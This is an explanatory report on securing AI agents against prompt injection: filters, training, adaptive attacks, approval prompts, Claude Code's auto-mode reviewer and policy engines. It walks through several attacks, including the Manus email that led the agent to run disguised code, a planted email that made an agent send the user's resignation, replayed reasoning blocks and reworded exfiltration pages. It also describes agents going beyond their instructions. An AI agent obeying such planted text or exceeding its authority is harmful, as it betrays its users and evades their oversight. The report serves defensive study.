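Companies are also slow to give up standing access. In a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, cited by the technical publisher O'Reilly, 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access, which gives an identity a privilege only for as long as a task needs it. In a Delinea survey, 74% of organisations said that agents and other non-human identities need standing access to keep services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. CyberArk and Delinea both sell access management,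 so they gain from finding a problem.

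## Filters and model training against injected instructions

An agent with a correct identity and narrow permissions still reads whatever strangers send its user, so vendors also try to stop planted instructions in two main ways. They screen the agent's inputs and outputs with a classifier, a model that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious, and they train the agent's own model to obey only certain sources. Both defences have improved since 2025, but a single figure rarely captures how much, because the result depends on who attacks and how many times they try.

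### Screening text with a classifier

A typical injection classifier is a small language model trained on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. It scores each email or web page before the agent's model receives the text, and the software withholds or flags anything that scores too high. Another classifier can check the agent's replies and tool calls. Because the agent's model stays the same, a company can add a filter to a product it didn't build.

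PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft combines a classifier called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. Meta publishes a package of filters called LlamaFirewall. According to VentureBeat, two of its components together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks for testing defences.

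Classifiers learn from existing attacks. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing their instructions to the employee. Tests by He and colleagues showed the same weakness in many defences, which stopped nearly every attack that openly told the model to ignore its instructions but did much worse when the attacker presented the request as part of a routine office procedure.

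A developer can make a classifier stricter, but it will then flag more harmless messages. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary mail. Out of 10,000 messages, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one attack. An employee who checks the flagged messages will find that almost all are harmless, and will probably stop checking.

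Warnings can also come too late. Manus is an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail and other accounts. When security researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with a hidden instruction, Manus warned its user that the email was malicious. But the researchers noticed that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction when a security check interrupted it. They then disguised a small, harmless program so that the check wouldn't recognise it, and Manus ran the program on its servers, apparently while trying to decode the email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus warned the owner only after the code had run.

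Manus ran code from a stranger's email and relied on a check to catch anything dangerous. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the researchers say their method no longer works. A more reliable design would refuse to run any code that arrives by email, whether or not it looks suspicious.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Training is meant to change how the agent's model responds to the injected instructions it receives, which a filter does not do. Developers put attacks into training examples, such as a web page that contains a command, and reward the model for completing the user's task without obeying the command. This is meant to teach the model to follow the order of authority marked by the role tags, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy.

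How well training protects a model depends heavily on which attacks it is trained against. In image recognition research, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training helped only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against attacks of the same general kind.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI built an automated attacker by training a language model to find injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI trains the agent's model on the attacks it finds.

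In one case, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead followed the instructions in the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the automated attacker found kinds of attack that its human testers had missed. The automated attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning.

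Ranking text by source helps only if an attacker can't forge the source. Ye and colleagues' experiments exploited this weakness with imitation reasoning, and Willison (2026) describes a related one in products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies return a model's reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which researchers found they could replay in other sessions and to other models. A model that received a block containing reasoning about leaking data was much more likely to go along with the plan than if the same idea had come from a web page. After the researchers reported the problem, the attacks stopped working.

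### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually measure a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. The simplest method is to run a fixed set of existing attacks, often written against other models. Every defence then faces the same test, and the results are easy to repeat. But developers can train on similar examples, and an attacker whose first email fails can write a different one.

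An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat the particular defence in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences concern prompt injection, and the other two concern jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

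The team used three kinds of automated attack that repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. They checked the successful attacks themselves, because automated graders can be fooled too. The table gives the automated results for the injection defences.

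| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
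| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a secret to repeat, and treats failure as a sign of injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request, and blocks tool calls that occur both times | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

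Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. PromptGuard is a version of the classifier in Meta's package, so the 1.75% attack success rate that Meta measured on a fixed benchmark may not hold for long against an attacker who studies the filter. Nasr and colleagues didn't test Meta's two components together, but they found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

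On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers between them succeeded in all. Even with the filters at their strictest setting, the human attackers produced 123 successful injections. Many of the injections that got past the filters contained no obvious attempt to override the user, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers.

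The automated attackers had advantages that most criminals lack. Those attacking filters received the filter's confidence score after each try, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what happened. The researchers argue that security engineers should assume an attacker knows the design, and that a defence isn't strong if a few days of computing can break it. This is a fair standard for judging whether a defence can be broken, but it doesn't give the odds that an ordinary phishing campaign will succeed. An attacker can also gain some of the researchers' advantages by buying the same product and practising on their own account.

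In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) suggest that an attacker may not need much practice to succeed. They gave an agent a fake secret with instructions to keep it confidential, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained a request to send the secret out. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused all ten types of attack in the basic set, each run 20 times. Rewording the request so that sending the secret looked like a routine part of the task raised the success rate to 40% across eight versions and to 100% for two of them.

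They also rewrote one of those two successful pages five times. The new versions succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. But 13 pages the researchers wrote from scratch around new pretexts failed in all 130 runs, so inventing a new attack may still be hard even though rewording a known one is easy.

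The model seems to have reacted to specific words. It never leaked the secret when one of these later pages called it a credential. Removing the confidentiality rule raised leaks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Rewriting the rule to forbid disclosure "in any form" cut leaks to zero, but the rate was 48.8% with a version that listed forbidden behaviours without that phrase. An operator couldn't easily have predicted which wording would work.

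Filters did better in Rahman and Kim's tests than in Nasr and colleagues'. A separate detector flagged every reworded attack and no harmless pages, although nobody was trying to evade it. The ChatGPT product also resisted in all 48 valid trials, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine from outside. Products include protections that a bare model lacks, so tests of the model alone can overstate the danger to users. Training was less effective, and an agent whose model had been trained with SecAlign, a published defence, still leaked in 32.5% of runs.

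He and colleagues attacked the leading defences with Nasr and colleagues' methods and got success rates between 29.5% and 82.0%. Their own defence, which checks the agent's tool calls instead of the text it has read, limited attackers to a 6.6% success rate with Google's Gemini 2.5. They rightly gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but outsiders may try harder to break it than the people who built it.

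### From one attempt to many

A success rate per attempt can look negligible and still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be checked against published results. The table applies the formula to the one-attempt success rates of four Claude models and compares its predictions with the measured rates.

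| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

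The company Gray Swan tests AI systems by attacking them. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The formula's estimate is always too high, and the error is largest when there are many attempts.

This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If one task in ten falls to 10% of attempts and the other nine never fall, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on only the vulnerable one, a rate of 10% rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance. The lower overall rate does not protect someone whose agent does the vulnerable task.

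However, an attacker can learn from failed attempts. According to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's testing software adjusts its approach after each failure, so a later attempt can be more likely to succeed than an earlier one. The formula is therefore a rough guide. It works best for an attacker who sends the same email to n similar assistants and can expect to hijack n × p of them. If p is 0.2%, 10,000 emails would hijack about 20 assistants.

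### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

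| Model | Developer | In Anthropic's report, July 2026 | In OpenAI's report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | | 8.5% |

The two columns can't be merged into a ranking because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The tests must have used different attacks or settings. Within each column, Astra's rate is less than a third of its predecessor's, and Opus 5's is a little over a third of Opus 4.8's. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, so the 8.5% reflects both the model and those safeguards.

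Gray Swan is a third party, but its staff have written a paper with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and US and British government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a large public competition to attack agents. OpenAI's figure uses 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from such competitions in the first months of 2026. These are skilled attacks by real people, but they all predate Astra's release, so the test is a fixed set in Nasr and colleagues' sense. It measures how well existing attacks carry over to Astra, and people who can practise on Astra may do better.

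In OpenAI's own test with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the remaining failure rate of 0.21% per query, the formula would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 queries, compared with 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ in many ways, but OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so one would expect them to do best against it. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right on them.

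Attacks through outside content have been harder to stop than attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside material. For Astra, OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance to direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. An agent that reads mail depends mostly on its resistance to attacks in outside content, which is the weaker of the two defences.

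The same model can also be safe in one job and vulnerable in another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards cut the 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat took these figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

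Anthropic tested its browser extension with and without the safeguards around the model, which include classifiers. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Three other Claude models had rates between 12.0% and 13.8% without safeguards, and between 1.9% and 2.4% with the new ones. In this test, better safeguards reduced successful attacks more than a better model did. However, the attacker combined known techniques, whereas Nasr and colleagues built their attacks for each defence.

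The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments compromised. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. The true probability is probably lower, for the same reason that Opus 4.5's result in Gray Swan's test was lower than the formula predicted, but Anthropic writes that a 1% success rate is still "meaningful risk".

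The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's newer results for browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations browser agents face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for ones it didn't think of.

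### Six thousand emails to one agent

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave a file of secrets to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Okta had tested through Telegram, and invited anyone to try to extract them by emailing the agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Willison, some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails, and nobody extracted a secret. Running the agent cost $500, and Google suspended the account because it was receiving so much mail.

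Zero successes in 6,000 emails still allows for a small success rate. If each email had succeeded with probability p, the chance of 6,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.05%. The true rate is therefore no higher than about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 1,400 emails.

The bound assumes that the emails were independent draws from the attacks one worries about. They probably weren't, since many participants must have tried the same well-known tricks. If the 6,000 emails contained only 200 different ideas, the bound would rise to about 1.5%. The bound also applies only to the people who took part. Willison finds the result impressive and thinks the AI companies' training is working, but he points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. He wouldn't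 use such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

Irarrázaval's instructions also made the agent's job easier. They told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. An assistant that only has to refuse can follow these rules without becoming less useful. The employee's mail assistant has to send information out when it replies to emails, so it must judge each time whether the sender should have that information, which the challenge didn't test.

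### OpenAI's expectation that the problem will last

In December 2025, when OpenAI described its automated attacker, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. It also said it can't easily offer deterministic guarantees, meaning protection that works every time, however the attacker words the text. Attacks succeed much less often against Opus 5 and Astra, which came out later, but neither developer has claimed such a guarantee.

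The comparison with scams fits the evidence fairly well. Banks and mail providers have made fraud harder without ending it, and fraudsters move to whatever still works. Attackers who use injection have one advantage over scammers, because every customer of an AI product may be using the same model, whereas people differ from one another. An email that works on one copy of the model has a good chance of working on the others until the developer notices and retrains it.

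OpenAI advises users not to give its agent broad orders, such as to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because such orders make it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up some of the convenience that led users to an agent. Meanwhile, only about a third of the 100 technical decision-makers VentureBeat surveyed said their organisation had bought tools to filter prompts and detect abuse.

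## Approval by people and by automatic reviewers

An approval prompt shows the user what an agent plans to do and lets it proceed only if she agrees, instead of judging the text the agent reads. In principle, this fills the gap that tokens and firewalls leave, because only the user knows what she wanted. BodySnatcher showed that approval fails when the platform mistakes somebody else for the user. It also fails when the right user clicks Allow without knowing what will follow.

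### What the prompt shows

Most research on approval prompts concerns coding agents, which ask permission before running commands on a developer's computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line, and some give no context.

The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a developer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. In one project, the usual command deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because it runs instructions from a project file that the approval prompt doesn't display. The prompt is the same both times, so the developer can't tell the difference by reading it carefully. *Don't Let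 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to prompts like this, and 80 to actions that nobody reviewed because the software approved them automatically.

People still approve many actions that exceed their request when the prompts are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of those approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action the rate falls to 32%, but about a third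 of participants still let the assistant read private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The study used no real money or mail, so participants had less reason to be careful than at home.

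### Why people stop reading

Approval prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task, and nearly all of them are harmless, so users learn to choose Allow, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are routine. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Part of the difference may be that they can judge a plan because it describes the work in terms of the task they set.

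*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that asks the user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second looks stricter but can be less safe, because by the three-hundredth request the user is approving without reading. Each extra prompt therefore makes the others less useful.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check agents' actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for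 how often and how long developers had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have approved out of fatigue.

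### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

A lasting approval usually applies to a name, such as a tool's or a script's, but the tool or script itself can change later. In the WhatsApp attack, the attacker changed the description of an approved tool, a change the agent's software could have detected.

A server can also change what a tool does without changing its description, which is harder to notice. The agent's software can't see a remote server's code, and as Yan points out, no central authority checks that MCP tools do what their descriptions say. Local scripts raise the same problem, because a developer who allowed a project's test script last week has also allowed whatever a colleague adds to it today. Software can compare a local script with the approved version, but with a remote server the user has to trust the operator or limit what the server receives.

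### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a classifier makes most approval decisions for the user. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of approval. Read-only tools and actions allowed by the user's own narrow rules run unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the developer can review them afterwards. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the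 first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't justify its actions to the classifier. But the classifier also can't tell where a detail came from, so a planted account number on an invoice would look like the supplier's own.

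A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid for a study comparing auto mode with human reviewers, and hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands. The article gives the totals and the two cells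 where the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. A tester reviewing every command alongside auto mode would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

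The testers were paid to finish a task on a project that wasn't theirs, so a developer with access to her company's live database might well do better than 13.6%, but she would have to do about six times better to match auto mode. In Anthropic's data from real use, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But these figures cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, a model graded them, and users had chosen their own mode, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

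The 11% miss rate is a share of dangerous commands, so the risk from an agent that runs all day depends on how often it attempts one. If it attempts one a day, auto mode would let one through about every nine days, and the chance of at least one getting through in 20 working days would be 90% if the misses were independent. Reviewers like the testers would let one through on most days. However, an agent that doesn't wait for approval gets more done, so it may also attempt more dangerous commands. The testers' miss rate was about eight times auto mode's, so an unattended agent that attempted eight times as many dangerous commands would do about as much damage as one supervised by reviewers like the testers.

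### Vague requests

Auto mode does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a set of proposed changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

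*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded what the user had authorised. Some of the 142 never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of those that did. The requests were meant to be hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, though vague requests are fairly common in practice.

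### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test models against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, in which a successful attack would, for example, steal data or commit fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

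The true failure rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded, as with the 6,000 emails to OpenClaw. If all the attempts were independent, the rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.0042)⁷²⁰ is about 5%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, so they will tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%, because (1 − 0.041)⁷² is about 5%. The right bound is somewhere between the two. Even the 4% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

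The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts. That is about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced 720 attempts, so the drop to none with auto mode on could easily be chance. Most of the protection evidently came from the models. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, tested the reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary traffic, but a user needs the reviewer most when an attack has already got past the model.

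### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

An automatic reviewer that reads only the command can miss hidden harm, just as a person can. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 coding tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a safe version that used the same command. They ran auto mode with substitute models as both agent and reviewer, so the results don't measure the product as sold. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the reviewer and 71.6% without it.

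Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without network access, gives a reviewing model a summary of the effects, and then keeps or discards the result. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, it cut the harm to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the safe twins. When the researchers gave their reviewer the full conversation but not the effects, it blocked 61.8% of the twins, so making a reviewer stricter is a poor substitute for showing it a command's effects. The researchers built both Caper and the benchmark, and none of the attacks tried to evade Caper. They recommend using it together with a sandbox, which restricts what an agent's commands can reach, and human review of high-stakes actions.

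In August 2026, Rehberger reported getting harmful code past Claude Code's auto mode in most of a small number of runs, according to Willison and Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Automatic review over a sandbox

The evidence favours automatic review over prompting a person for every command. The gap in the experiment is too large to be due only to its artificial setting, and the people whom automatic review would replace have often already turned their prompts off. Willison also thinks auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he objects to the 11% it misses, wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

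His last point is the main argument for treating auto mode as one layer. A classifier has to judge every command correctly, including commands whose effects it can't see. A sandbox that doesn't contain the customer database protects that database even when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic also found that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that sandboxing works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. An agent that must send email or change a live system also needs access that a sandbox would otherwise block.

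Those actions still justify asking a person for approval, provided there are few of them and each prompt shows the consequences. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, for which it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published tests of auto mode cover only Claude Code, where a developer can undo many mistakes through version control, but nobody can recall an email that an assistant has sent to a stranger.

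## Limits enforced outside the model

Training, filters and automatic reviewers all depend on a model making the right decision. Other controls apply a fixed rule in ordinary code, so the result is the same however the attacker words an email. An administrator can work out beforehand what such a rule will block, but nobody can reliably do this for a model.

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a reference monitor, the program that enforces access rules, must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of these conditions.

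### Giving the agent less access

The AWS and SANS guidance of September 2026, as Help Net Security reports it, applies access limits before data reaches the model. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot a question that it answers from a shared database. The software takes her identity and question, applies her permissions from the company's existing access system, and filters the results before passing them to the model. The model can't reveal the records she isn't cleared to see, because it never receives them. If the developer instead gave the model every matching record and told it to show each employee only what she is cleared to see, anyone who got the model to ignore that instruction could see the rest. Filtering may also block some harmless answers, such as the average salary in her department, because she doesn't have access to the individual salaries.

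Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would fix an MCP server that queries a whole database through a single account. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where Copilot retrieved only what the employee could open. To prevent that kind of theft, the agent needs less access than its user has.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that cover one task. A token records the task, the agent and the person who started it, and the agent's software exchanges that token for short-lived credentials for a specific action on a specific resource. On some platforms, developers have to build this themselves. AWS explains that the permissions of an agent's role apply by default to everything the agent does, so a developer who wants tighter limits has to request temporary credentials, which can differ for each tool.

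The six national agencies' guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), includes a scenario in which a company lets an agent write anywhere on its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An agent that could write only where software is installed would have applied the patch but been unable to delete the logs.

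Narrow access also blocks useful work that nobody planned for. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract that nobody asked it to sign. If its authority covers only approved invoices, it has to stop and ask, and the subscription may lapse before anybody replies.

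### Rules at each tool call

A company can also put a policy engine, a program that applies written rules, between the agent and its tools. The engine receives the tool's name, the inputs and the identity behind the call, and refuses any call that no rule permits. A rule for a customer-service agent might let it look up an order only if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, and refund up to £50 on that order. If a planted instruction makes the agent attempt a £5,000 refund, the engine refuses the call regardless of why the agent made it.

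Refusing tool calls by default protects against actions that nobody thought to forbid. If a supplier adds a delete function to a connector that could previously only read, the policy engine blocks it until somebody writes a rule allowing it. A list of forbidden actions would let the new function through. The AWS and SANS specialists call this default the most important design pattern for securing agents. They name Cedar, a rule language that AWS created, and Open Policy Agent as ways to implement it.

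The engine has to check every call, because permissions and circumstances change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent whose software checked permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who took over a scheduling component could use that old decision to reach account-management functions. The engine also has to cover every route to an action. In Li and colleagues' file-writing result, the check was in a single tool, so the shell could do what the file tool had blocked.

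The £50 rule makes a customer owed £60 wait for a person, but the agent can still issue ten wrongful £50 refunds unless another rule caps the total. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of permitted actions for this reason. It also warns that strict controls can push employees towards tools with fewer controls, and suggests telling operators which rule blocked a task and what would justify an exception.

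### An adaptive test of tool-call rules

Progent, a research system from 2025, checks each tool call against such rules. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and many filters had looked just as strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an attack designed for Progent. An out-of-band defence works outside the model.

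Progent checks actions with ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and, in the default configuration, can widen them after reading what the tools return. The researchers tried to exploit this by planting text that presented the malicious action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer, and averaged three runs on the first eight user tasks in each of three areas.

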